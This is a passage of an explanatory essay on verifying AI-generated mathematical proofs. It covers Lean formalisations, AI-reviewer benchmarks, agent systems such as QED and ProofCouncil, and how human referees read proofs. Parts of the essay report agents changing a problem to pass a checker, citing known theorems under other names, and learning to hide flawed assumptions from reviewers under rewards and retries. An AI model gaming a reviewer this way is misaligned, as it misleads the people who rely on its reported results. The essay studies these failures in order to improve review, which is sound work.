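grows without limit. A finite sum can't do that, so the primes never run out. It looks like a different proof from Euclid's, who multiplied the known primes together and added 1. But Mathlib's proof that the sum grows without limit counts numbers with only small prime factors, a lemma about those numbers uses the infinitude of primes, and Mathlib proves that by Euclid's method. The chain from the sum to Euclid's theorem has nine steps. No one would find it by eye, because the proof depends on 16,247 library items in all.

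The logic is valid because Euclid's proof doesn't use the sum, so each theorem in the chain has a complete proof from earlier ones. The lemma probably uses Euclid's theorem for convenience, as Nikolaou says, and could be rewritten to avoid it. If the axiom report is clean, relative circularity in Lean can't hide an open problem either, because everything the proof cites already has a proof.

A proof's dependence on an earlier proof of the same result matters when someone claims to have found a new or independent proof. In Mathlib, deriving the infinitude of primes from the sum over primes still relies on Euclid's proof, whereas Goldbach's proof and Furstenberg's topological proof are independent of it by Nikolaou's test. Dependence also matters when a proof is supposed to show what an agent can do, because an agent asked to prove a known theorem can find it in the library under another name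 and cite it. Neither the kernel check nor the axiom report would show this. In written mathematics, where no kernel has checked the library, a similar chain of citations may form a real cycle.

The search's obvious weakness is its list of equivalents. A person has to think of the statements that trivially imply the theorem, and the search will miss any left off the list.

### Formalising an argument to find its gaps

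Translating a paper into Lean can expose a missing step even when the translation fails. Theo works from the top down. It first proves the main theorem from the statements of a few lemmas, with `sorry` in place of their proofs, then tries to prove each lemma the same way. If it can't prove one of them, the kernel has already confirmed that the theorem follows from that lemma, so the reviewer has a conditional result whose condition is stated exactly. Reviewers who map arguments by hand are trying to produce the same kind of result.

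Soltani Moakhar and colleagues ran Theo on seven papers, five from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and two from OpenAI. Theo formalised the main theorems of all seven and, in the process, exposed a gap in the published proof of one of the STOC papers. They credit this to Theo checking every step against the paper's literal definitions, where a human reader would tend to supply the intended meaning. Five conference papers are too few to show how common gaps are, but expert referees had missed this one.

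An agent's failure to prove a lemma is weak evidence by itself, since the lemma may be true but beyond the agent's ability. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues call the gap they report "computer-verified". Reviewers should ask for similar verification, such as a formal counterexample to the step as written, before telling an author that a proof has failed.

Theo declares each earlier result that a paper cites as an axiom, with a link to its source, instead of proving it. The axiom report therefore also lists what the paper takes from others. Two of the seven papers needed no such axioms. For the other five, a reviewer can compare each entry with the cited paper.

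Under this sensible convention, the guarantee against circularity holds only within a single development. Suppose papers A and B each use the other's theorem to prove their own. Each formalisation declares the other's theorem as an axiom, and both compile. The cycle appears only when someone tries to replace the axioms with proofs and finds, as with sine, that neither theorem can be proved first. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues plan to link formalised papers in this way, though their aim is to let a verified theorem in one paper replace an axiom in another.

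### The check of the Riemann proof

Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No referee could have searched that many pages for a hidden assumption. Mathematicians ruled one out within a day by working through four questions that Buzzard had posted eight days before the release.

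**Does the formal statement match the informal one?** The target was Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which Sutherland quotes. It states that every complex number s where zeta is 0 has real part ½, excluding the known zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the point 1, where zeta has no finite value. The definition takes two lines, and a mathematician can compare it with a textbook in a minute. It depends on Mathlib's definition of zeta, which experts had vetted long before. Loeffler and Stoll described both definitions in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so neither Alpöge nor Claude helped choose the target.

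Size alone can make it hard to check whether a proof's code compiles. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until he could compile it on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, Sutherland reported that all 175,187 files compiled without errors, and dozens of other people soon did the same.

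**Does it prove that exact statement?** A file can give the name `RiemannHypothesis` to a different statement, and a reader might not notice. Members of the Lean community therefore wrote a separate file of the kind Rute had proposed, containing only the statement and Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had the same statement. Sutherland also found that the proof's copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had altered its definitions.

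Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the complete proof. One of them, con-leche, checked 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes, and it comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem as long as standard set theory is consistent. On the first evening, some runs were still unfinished, and older versions of two checkers returned no verdict because they didn't support one construction in the proof. By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had declared "full confidence" in the result.

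The statement has no extra hypotheses, its definitions come from Mathlib, and the axiom report lists only the three standard axioms. The 17 million lines may contain clumsy or pointless steps, but they can't contain an equivalent-strength assumption, and no one had to read them to know that. The check doesn't show why the theorem is true or which step was the hard one. It also applies only to the statements as written. For example, Alpöge's release includes a "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis", but Sutherland notes that this refers only to the Dirichlet L-functions, one family of functions related to zeta, whereas mathematicians sometimes use the name more broadly.

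### A written proof and its formal version

OpenAI's proof of blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations came as both a paper and a Lean development. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean code does not establish that the paper is correct, though readers may assume it does.

In a small test case, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra was given a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. Asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. The Lean code therefore compiles even though the written proof is wrong.

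When the only test is whether the code compiles, the system keeps revising its translation until the kernel accepts it, and a revision that repairs a mistake in the written proof counts as a success. The worse the written proof, the more the formal one has to depart from it. A written argument that assumes its own conclusion could therefore come with a valid Lean proof of the same theorem.

Bastounis and colleagues found a lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper that the Lean kernel hasn't checked as stated. For a smooth periodic function F of two variables, the lemma bounds the first m derivatives of the function whose derivative in a certain direction is F. The paper's bound uses m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest Lean theorems use m + 5.

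The paper seems to be right here, and a reader can see why from the argument that Bastounis and colleagues quote. F can be broken into waves with frequencies k = (k₁, k₂). Undoing the derivative can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|ᵐ. Controlling m + 4 derivatives of F lowers the bound on each wave by a factor of (1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺⁴. Together these factors give (1 + |k|)⁻³, which has a finite sum over a two-dimensional grid because 3 is more than 2. The Lean proof uses a cruder estimate that needs one more derivative. This makes no difference to the blowup theorem, since F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order.

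Their other main example departs further from the paper. The paper bounds a term involving the pressure using one measure of the size of a velocity field. The Lean version needs a second measure, which involves the field's rate of change, and its proof uses different inequalities. Neither bound obviously implies the other.

Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. They conclude that it needs the same peer review as any other paper, which seems right. A correct formal proof does at least establish that the written proof's conclusion isn't false, so they go a little far in holding that it provides no information about the written proof. They also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a problem they consider even harder than the halting problem. That is a worst-case result, and a careful reader can still compare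 one paper with one Lean file.

Despite the mismatch, a reader who only needs to know that blowup occurs can rely on the Lean theorem, but one who wants to reuse the lemma about derivatives should cite the Lean version, with m + 5, or check the paper's proof by hand. Torres points out that the Riemann proof doesn't have this problem, because Alpöge released only the Lean code and no written proof.

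### The dispute over Connes' conjecture

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of Connes' rigidity conjecture, with 37,000 lines of Lean. Alain Connes had proposed around 1980 that any group with two particular properties can be recovered from an algebra built out of it. The first property is ICC, meaning that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. The second is Kazhdan's property (T), a strong form of rigidity. A counterexample is a pair of different groups that have both properties and the same algebra.

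A day later, J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas posted a paper calling the disproof invalid. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician's account on Mastodon, quoted its abstract, which ends "The conjecture remains open." According to 梦晨, Nielsen traced OpenAI's code line by line and concluded that one of the groups has neither property. A central element, meaning one that commutes with every element of the group, has only itself as a conjugate, so a group with a central element besides the identity can't be ICC. Nielsen argued that this group has such an element, and that the code's lemmas about ICC concern a related object rather than the group itself.

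Nielsen offered three possible explanations: the code's property (T) isn't Kazhdan's, the proof covers only part of the group, or the group in the code isn't the one in OpenAI's written description. The paper was more cautious elsewhere, leaving open whether the other group is ICC and conceding that the effect of the ICC lemmas on the final group depends on how two parts of the construction fit together.

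Nielsen also wrote both objections in Lean, and they compile without `sorry`. OpenAI's proof compiles too. If both used the same definitions, together they would prove a contradiction. So if Lean is consistent, they must define the group or some property differently, and neither refutes the other just by compiling.

A reviewer can settle this without tracing 37,000 lines, by reading the formal definitions of ICC, property (T) and the algebra, and preferably proving that they agree with the standard ones. The kernel has already verified that OpenAI's groups have the two properties as OpenAI defines them, which rules out the possibility that the proof covers only part of the group. If the definitions agree with the standard ones, the theorem holds even if the written description of the groups is wrong, because any pair of groups with these properties is a counterexample.

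Nobody seems to have published a point-by-point reply to Nielsen. *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) separately refutes the conjecture by constructing another pair of groups. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) concludes that the conjecture would be false even if someone later found a flaw in OpenAI's argument. *Lean Pool* (2026), which describes an AI-maintained archive of formal mathematics, lists a Lean version of Zhou's counterexample under the heading "Conditional formalization", so readers know before opening the file that it contains assumptions to look for.

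## How well AI reviewers find hidden assumptions

Most research arguments are never formalized in Lean, and when one is, somebody still has to read its hypotheses. An AI reviewer can read either the informal argument or the Lean version in minutes. In tests from 2025 and 2026, AI reviewers caught many of the faults that experts had found in AI-written proofs, but they also accepted many bad proofs. We don't yet know how often they miss circular arguments.

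### Two benchmarks

The circular proof of the triangle inequality in the first section comes from RFMDataset, a set of 200 problems, with 52 from junior high school, 88 from senior high school and 60 from university courses. Guo and colleagues had each of ten models write one proof per problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro then marked each proof right or wrong and identified which of ten kinds of error, including circular reasoning, it contained.

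The best model got 59.5% of the proofs right, and four models got 15% or fewer. Most errors were logical violations, vague arguments, incomplete proofs or "hidden assumptions". Guo and colleagues use "hidden assumptions" to mean applying a theorem without establishing its conditions. Circular reasoning was among the less common errors.

To check the judge, human annotators marked 240 of the proofs pass or fail. The correlation between their marks and the judge's was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When they disagreed, the judge had usually been too strict. For instance, it failed a sound proof of the divisibility test for 11 because the proof used standard rules about remainders without deriving them. But the annotators did not check the judge's error labels, so the 0.88 doesn't show whether the judge was right when it called a proof circular.

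Scores also depend heavily on which model is the judge. Proofs by one version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 37% when Gemini judged them, 56.5% when the same DeepSeek model judged its own work, and 65.5% when Doubao judged them.

AdvancedMathBench, which Kong and colleagues released in July 2026, has harder problems and tests reviewing separately from proving. For the reviewing test, experts with PhD-level training read 888 AI-written proofs from start to finish and marked the first fatal error in each flawed one. Eleven models then judged the same proofs. Here are four of them:

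| Reviewer | Sound proofs it accepted | Flawed proofs it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 79% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 62% |

The two reviewers that caught the most flawed proofs also rejected about a fifth of the sound ones. Of the 95 sound proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected, 94 had only skipped a routine step, used an equivalent formulation or departed from its preferred notation. Companies have since released stronger models, so these rates are probably out of date, but the trade-off between catching flawed proofs and accepting sound ones is likely to persist.

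Some of the correct rejections were for the wrong reason. Kong and colleagues also scored whether each reviewer found the same error as the experts, with partial credit for an incomplete match. On flawed proofs, GPT-5.5 scored 73 out of 100 for its verdicts but 55 when its reasons counted too.

### How many circular proofs get through

Kong and colleagues define circular reasoning much as Guo and colleagues do. They give the example of a model that assumed a relation was a partial order while trying to prove that it was one.

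In the part of the benchmark where models write proofs, circular reasoning accounted for 4 of the 94 failed proofs by GPT-5.5 and 11 of the 177 by a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview. An automatic verifier determined which proofs had failed, so these counts omit any circular proofs it accepted.

In the reviewing test, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 flawed proofs, of which 3 were circular. Intern-S2-Preview accepted 251, of which 6 were circular. These counts can't be turned into miss rates because Kong and colleagues do not report how many of the 888 proofs were circular. At least six were, since Intern-S2-Preview accepted six, so if the labels are consistent, GPT-5.5 missed at most half of the circular proofs, and perhaps far fewer. Neither benchmark provides a closer measure of how well AI reviewers detect circularity.

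Neither benchmark has a category for equivalent-strength reductions. All the problems have known solutions, so a model never needs to rely on an open conjecture, but it can still assume a lemma that is as hard as the problem itself. Kong and colleagues would probably class such a proof as an "unjustified logical leap". These leaps account for 51 of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, more than any other kind of error.

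One proof in the benchmark makes such a leap when trying to show that, of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle is the shortest. The model uses calculus to show that any shortest curve must bend by the same amount everywhere, which makes it a circle. It then concludes that the circle is the shortest curve. The experts marked this step as fatal because the model never proves that a shortest curve exists.

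The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest whole number. Let N be the largest. If N were more than 1, then N² would be larger, so N must be 1. This conclusion is absurd, so any reader will look for the missing premise. Readers have less reason to look for it in the argument about the circle, because the circle is in fact the shortest curve.

The assumption that a shortest curve exists is also equivalent to the theorem. The model uses calculus to derive the theorem from the assumption, and the theorem implies the assumption because if the circle is the shortest curve, then a shortest curve exists. The experts also marked a harmless sign error four steps before the assumption. A reviewer that stopped at the first error would have reported the sign error and missed the assumption.

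### QED

An and colleagues built their system, QED, for open problems, whereas benchmarks use problems with known answers. They designed it around seven faults they had seen in ordinary coding agents.

| What went wrong | What QED does about it |
|---|---|
| A session that had written a proof accepted its own reasoning | The verifier runs in a separate session and sees only the problem and the proof |
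| Models invented or misquoted theorems | The prover quotes each cited result exactly, and the verifier looks it up |
| Models spent pages on easy steps and skipped hard ones | The prover tags every hard original step and writes it out in full |
| Models dropped a plan at the first difficulty | One agent plans the proof and another writes it; a third decides whether to revise the proof, revise the plan or start again |
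| A verifier with too many things to check missed serious faults | The verifier checks the proof's structure first and its individual steps later |
| Models changed the problem | The verifier compares the problem with the proved claim word by word |
| A single model's blind spots limited the whole system | Several models can write and check proofs in parallel |

The verifier starts with the word-by-word comparison, then checks that the proof covers every part of the problem. It then opens each cited source, confirms the title and authors, finds the quoted statement, and checks that the proof meets the statement's conditions. The prover must also set out how the main claim breaks down into subgoals, and the verifier rejects the proof if the subgoals form a cycle or if any of them is never proved. Experts can add their own rules. The verifier checks the proof line by line only after it passes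 all of these checks.

The line-by-line check also covers the tags. A tagged step may not contain words like "clearly" or "obviously". The verifier also flags hard steps that lack a tag and routine steps that have one, so a prover can't hide the difficult part by tagging everything.

These checks do much of the mapping described in the second section. For example, the citation check should stop an agent from citing Robin's 1984 paper as a proof of Robin's inequality. But none of them tests whether an unproved step is as hard as the theorem. QED would reject a proof with such a step as incomplete, without reporting whether filling the gap would take a paragraph or a new theory.

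Seven experts or groups of experts contributed 18 research projects that, as far as they knew, nobody had solved. QED solved five of them without mathematical help, for about $50 to $1,000 each. The experts confirmed that the proofs were correct and original, and compared three of the results to work in established specialist journals.

In the runs where GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidates, and the experts agreed with it on all 17. If a fraction p of accepted proofs are wrong, the chance of 17 correct ones in a row is (1 − p)¹⁷, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.16. So, with 95% confidence, at most about 16% of accepted proofs are wrong. That is a good result, but the error rate could still be fairly high. If one accepted proof in twenty were wrong, all 17 would still be correct about 42% of the time.

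The calculation also assumes that the 17 proofs are independent, which they probably aren't. QED proved ten statements with GPT-5.5 for one project on fluid equations, and a verifier that is reliable on one of them is likely to be reliable on the others.

An and colleagues report no expert review of the 197 rejected candidates. Without one, nobody knows how many sound proofs the verifier rejected, or whether it rejected the bad ones for the right reasons. A verifier that rejected nearly everything could also have a perfect record on the few proofs it accepted. The 197 may well include circular arguments, but someone would have to read them to find out how many there are and whether the verifier detected the circularity.

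### Correct answers to easier problems

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in which an author agent writes a proof and a critic agent reviews each draft, both using GPT-5.5 Pro. The team ran the system on 30 open problems from mathematical researchers, who had commented on 21 of the answers by July. Five answers were complete solutions, two more looked promising, eight contained useful partial progress, and four contained little. In the remaining two, the system had correctly solved an easier problem than the one the researcher meant.

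Schmitt and colleagues noticed this mistake themselves. The critic had accepted the author agent's reading of the problem, and the researchers think a critic inside the system is unlikely to catch this kind of mistake. They also had GPT-5.5 Pro audit the run logs, but the audit only estimated progress and described how drafts got stuck.

A word-by-word comparison like QED's might not help if the problem itself is ambiguous. For example, in a project on wave equations, QED found a correct solution that was a degenerate case, and the experts realised that the conditions they had written down were too weak. They strengthened the conditions, and QED solved the new version.

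ProofCouncil also attempted a second set of ten First Proof questions. It submitted nine answers, and expert referees judged six of them correct up to minor revisions. On the eighth question, the critic accepted a proof whose central technical claim had no support in the sources it cited. This is very close to what Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call premise smuggling. The critic had instructions to look for unproved essential lemmas and to verify cited results on the web.

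Schmitt and colleagues then tested whether GPT-5.5 Pro could find the problem with some help. Given only the proof, it partly identified the weak point but recommended minor revisions. After it was shown a human solution, it recommended major revisions and recognised that the missing part was substantial. It concluded that the central claim was unproved only after it was given the referees' reports. The model could therefore recognise the gap once it had a complete proof for comparison. Reviewers of open problems have no such proof, so equivalent-strength assumptions may be easiest to miss there.

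The tenth question shows why it helps to bring in a reviewer that hasn't seen earlier drafts. The critic, which kept its conversation history between rounds, accepted the proof seven times. Each time, the system asked a fresh critic to confirm the decision, and the fresh critic refused. The human referees agreed with the fresh critics and called the proof incomplete. On the third question, however, the critics rejected every draft, although the referees found the answer correct, needing only minor revisions.

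### Published papers and a 940-page draft

Mathematicians also use AI reviewers outside of experiments. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, reports using AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, all of them real. One was in a paper Castillo-Ramirez co-wrote, where a proof misdescribed the kernels of certain maps, although the theorem still seems to hold. Some of the other papers stated theorems that have counterexamples.

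Five correct flags out of five are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 45%, by the same calculation as for QED. Castillo-Ramirez also points out that nobody knows how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers, and the account doesn't describe any of the five as a circular argument. More importantly, a claim that a lemma fails for n = 2 takes minutes to check, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. An objection about circularity can be just as quick to check if the AI reviewer supplies a short derivation of the suspect premise from the conclusion.

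People also used AI models to check a much longer text in November. On the day that Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo proposing a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis (*Hurried Announcement*, 2026). Masullo had written it without AI, and the number theorist Brian Conrad had studied it for months and given extensive feedback. Vakil wrote that it was "so far looking good". About eight hours later, he added an update, which Torres quotes, saying that several people had reported problems "identified with the assistance of different AI models".

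The quoted update does not specify what the problems were or whether Masullo could repair them. They might be circular steps, false lemmas or gaps that could be filled in a page. The case is good evidence that AI reviewers are fast, since 940 pages in eight hours is about two pages a minute, but it does not yet show that they can find a hidden assumption that an expert missed.

### Why a clean review can mislead

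If an AI reviewer misses a fault once, it will probably miss it again. Kong and colleagues trained their own verifier and tested it on 94 proofs it had not seen in training. On a single reading, it accepted 23% of the flawed proofs. When a proof had to pass eight readings, the figure fell to 15%. If the readings had been independent, fewer than one flawed proof in 100,000 would have passed all eight. So the readings mostly missed the same faults, and passing eight of them is only slightly better evidence that a proof is sound than passing one.

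The problem is likely to be worse when the reviewer is the same model that wrote the proof, because it may find the same false lemma plausible both times. An and colleagues saw this in their early attempts, before they built QED's checks. But GPT-5.5 was also checking its own proofs in the runs that produced the 17 correct acceptances, so separate sessions and narrow questions may offset much of the problem. Using a different model as the reviewer is still a sensible precaution.

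A true conclusion can also make a bad argument look good. Examples are the circle proof and the flawed proof of a true inequality that GPT-6 Astra Ultra repaired while translating it into Lean for Bastounis and colleagues. A reviewer that fills gaps this way will approve arguments it has partly written itself. Neither benchmark measures the size of this effect, which would require comparing similar flawed arguments for true and false conclusions.

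This also matters for Masullo's draft. Alpöge's release included a Lean proof of a Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but the fact that a hypothesis is true is no evidence that a particular argument for it works.

A third weakness appears when agents learn to satisfy the reviewer. Suppose an agent writes 100 flawed proofs, 80 with an obvious assumption and 20 with a well-hidden one. If the reviewer catches 90% of the obvious cases and 40% of the hidden ones, it accepts 8 of the first kind and 12 of the second. The share of flawed proofs with a well-hidden assumption rises from 20% before review to 60% after it. Training the agent on the accepted proofs would then give it more examples of well-hidden assumptions than of obvious ones.

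Retries have a similar effect even without training. QED shows the prover why the verifier rejected its last attempt, which helps it fix real errors but can also help it rephrase them. If a reviewer wrongly accepts 5% of flawed proofs and an agent submits 20 flawed versions, the probability that at least one passes is 64%, assuming each has an independent chance. Reviewers should therefore ask how many versions came before the one they are reading.

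An and colleagues observed agents changing a problem to get past a checker, but they did not test whether rewarding agents for passing review leads to better-hidden assumptions. The worry is reasonable, and developers can take simple precautions. They can reserve one reviewer for finished proofs and never show the agent its reports. They can also reward an agent for stating plainly that its result is conditional.

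Training rewards affect reviewers too. When Kong and colleagues rewarded their verifier only for correct verdicts, the share of flawed proofs it caught rose from 52% to 67%. When they also rewarded it for giving the right reason, it caught 72%.

### A review protocol

A reviewer can give an AI model four jobs, each in a new session without the author's notes or earlier reviews. A person should be able to check each answer quickly.

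1. **Statement.** Remove the theorem from the text and ask the model for the strongest statement that the proof establishes. In another session, compare that statement with the original problem word by word. If the problem has more than one reading, ask the person who posed it which one they meant.
2. **Citations.** For every outside result, ask for the source, the exact wording, the conditions, and the place where the proof verifies each condition. Ask whether the source proves the result outright or only under an assumption, and whether its proof relies on the theorem under review.
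3. **Key assumption.** Ask which claim would be hardest to replace if someone deleted it, and which lines prove it. Put this question to at least two different models and look into every claim they name.
4. **Converse.** Give the model the key assumption, the theorem and a list of accepted facts, but not the proof. Ask for a short derivation of each statement from the other. Then delete the starting statement from each derivation and ask whether the rest still works.

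For the circle proof, a good answer to the first question would be "if a shortest curve exists, it is a circle", which differs from the theorem. The second would turn up little, since the proof uses only standard calculus. The answer to the third should be the existence of a shortest curve, which no line of the proof establishes. The answer to the fourth is a one-line derivation of existence from the theorem, and it does depend on the theorem. A reviewer would then know that the proof has a gap and that filling it would complete the proof.

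The evidence for the four questions is uneven:

| Question | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Statement | QED includes the word-by-word comparison, but An and colleagues did not measure its separate effect. They did not test removing the theorem. |
| Citations | The small trials by An and colleagues and by Sun, described in the second section, both favour checking sources, but Sun's checker also failed to verify some valid proofs. |
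| Key assumption | QED's tags helped the prover on two problems. Asking a reviewer to name the hardest claim is a different task, which An and colleagues did not test. |
| Converse | Neither QED nor ProofCouncil asks this. Li and colleagues tested a related method, but only on pairs of formal statements. |

The protocol as a whole is therefore a proposal. The converse question is probably its most doubtful part, because a model may fail to find a short derivation that exists.

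Anyone who plans to rely on the protocol can test it first with planted faults. The tester starts with proofs that experts have confirmed, and in each one replaces the proof of the hardest lemma with a citation that doesn't support the lemma, or with an argument that assumes the theorem in other words. The tester also includes unaltered proofs, so that a reviewer can't do well by rejecting everything. If the AI reviewer catches all of 30 planted faults, its miss rate on faults of that kind is below about 10%, with 95% confidence. Getting the bound under 5% takes 59 faults without a miss. Planted faults may be easier to find than those an agent produces while trying to pass review, so some test cases should come from rejected drafts that an expert has read.

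## What human referees should check, and how to report the verdict

An AI reviewer can point to a suspect step, but a person still has to decide whether the theorem stands. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson wrote in *Desperately Seeking Mathematical Truth* (2008) that some referees check every line, but many don't. According to Nathanson, a typical referee reads the introduction and the theorems, looks quickly through the proofs, and recommends publication if nothing seems wrong.

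In *Peer Review and Knowledge by Testimony in Mathematics* (2010), Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove asked journal editors whether referees must check every proof in detail. The editors had no common rule requiring this, so publication alone doesn't show that anyone did. For *Checking Correctness in Mathematical Peer Review* (2024), Greiffenhagen drew on 95 interviews with editors and more than 100 referee reports and other letters. Mathematicians valued refereeing but did not think it guaranteed correctness, and referees sometimes disagreed about whether an argument with gaps was a proof.

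### How mathematicians read a proof

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates as they judged short proofs. The mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often, probably because they were working out what justified each step. This is a good way to notice a missing reason between two lines, but it is less useful for detecting an equivalent-strength reduction, which may have no such gap.

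Mathematicians disagree even about elementary proofs. *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports that 109 mathematicians read the same calculus argument and disagreed about whether it was valid. Most of those who accepted it still did so after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised. A verdict of "correct" or "incomplete" therefore partly reflects the referee's own standard, so the referee should also say exactly which step is in question.

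An author's reputation also affects how mathematicians read proofs. *Why and How Mathematicians Read Proofs* (Mejía-Ramos and Weber, 2014) surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments. When they read published proofs, they mostly looked for ideas rather than errors, and they commonly relied on the reputation of the author and the journal. They described refereeing as a substantially different activity, so the survey doesn't show that referees rely on reputation to the same degree.

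Smaller studies suggest that reputation still has some effect on checking. Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians judge proofs and found that their approach depended on whether a student or a mathematician had written the proof. In three experiments, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos (2009) found that students and mathematicians sometimes rated an argument as more persuasive when it carried an expert's name. They propose that the name matters only when readers are already unsure about the argument. A referee who meets an unfamiliar lemma is unsure in the same way.

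Referees also let authors skip steps. In *Intentional Gaps in Mathematical Proofs* (2003), Don Fallis distinguished steps that an author worked out but didn't write down from "untraversed" gaps, which the author never worked through. Line Edslev Andersen interviewed mathematicians about refereeing for *Acceptable Gaps in Mathematical Proofs* (2020) and concluded that their habits limit how many gaps of certain kinds are published. Roughly, a referee accepts a gap that a specialist could fill and asks the author about the rest.

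### Habits that fail when the author is a research agent

Referees should first stop relying on trust in the author. Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, points out that whoever spent months on a proof usually knew where it was weak, and referees could question that person. A research agent's proof may have no such person. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes an OpenAI statement in which the company's staff take responsibility for the correctness of some manuscripts, "while the mathematical arguments themselves were generated by our system". A company can take responsibility by withdrawing a bad paper, but that doesn't help a referee decide which lemma to check most carefully.

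When a careful mathematician skips a step with "by a standard argument", the omission is weak evidence that the step is easy, but an agent may write the same words without having worked out the step. Gemini, for example, called a false premise about the Φ⁴₃ measure a fundamental result. Referees should therefore ask an agent to fill in steps that they would let a colleague skip.

Tao's point about polished writing applies to finished papers in general. Lemire (2026), a journal editor, writes in *Writing a paper is no longer a signal* that even a highly productive professor used to manage only about five solid papers a year. Kostakos (2026) goes further in *Ignore the Writing*, arguing that referees should mostly disregard the prose.

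Referees also know where people tend to make mistakes, and they skim the rest. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that AI proofs can contain mistakes that nobody who understood the terms would make. A referee who skips the definitions because no specialist would get them wrong could miss such a mistake. The developer's confidence is a poor substitute for checking. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* notes that experts later rejected one answer that the company had been confident in.

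The mathematicians in the 2014 survey often tried a step on a specific example, and that works just as well on an AI agent's lemma. Looking for the main idea also works just as well, provided that the referee then asks which line establishes it.

### Aaronson's ten signs

Experts also have shortcuts for deciding whether a claimed breakthrough deserves a full reading. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson listed ten in a 2008 blog post, *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough Is Wrong*. He meant them for papers written by people, and no one seems to have measured how well they work on AI text. The judgements in the right-hand column are rough.

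| Sign that the claim is wrong | Does it still work on AI text? |
|---|---|
| The authors don't use TeX, the standard software for typesetting mathematics | No. Agents use it by default |
| The authors don't understand the question | Yes. Agents sometimes solve an easier problem |
| The method would also prove something much stronger, perhaps false | Yes. This was the XORSAT objection to Deolalikar |
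| The method conflicts with a known impossibility result that the authors never mention | Yes, with some false alarms |
| The claims become vaguer towards the end | Weakly. An agent can stay confident throughout |
| The paper goes straight into technicalities without a new idea | Weakly. Correct AI proofs can read this way too |
| The paper doesn't build on earlier work | Weakly. Agents may invent citations or omit real sources |
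| Much of the paper is standard material | Partly. It helps to see which hard steps get little space |
| The authors dwell on practical or philosophical importance | No. An agent can easily leave this out |
| The techniques seem too weak for the problem | Less than it did |

The entries about earlier work and weak techniques draw heavily on ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that one of them showed that some groups are not sofic, meaning roughly that simpler groups can't approximate them in a certain way. The key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both papers, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". A referee who rejected the proof because its tools looked too simple would have been wrong.

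Experts found those sources by reading closely. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Howlett that he had engaged with the result as if a person had written it. Another of the ten results, on packing balls in high dimensions, relied on an uncredited argument that Steven Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016. The missing attribution is mainly a matter of credit, but tracing a key step to its first appearance also helps referees find hidden assumptions, because the original paper usually states the conditions under which the step works.

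The sign about impossibility results sometimes gives false alarms. For example, it flags OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which was correct but did not discuss the known barriers. A referee who has an hour should still check that sign and the two above it in the table first, because those three concern the mathematics and the other seven mostly concern how the author presents it. A paper that shows none of the ten signs still needs a full reading.

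### The October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts, grouped by the open problem they addressed. It had tried about 4,000 problems and reported progress on 372. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% of the headline results had complete Lean proofs, though at that point nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

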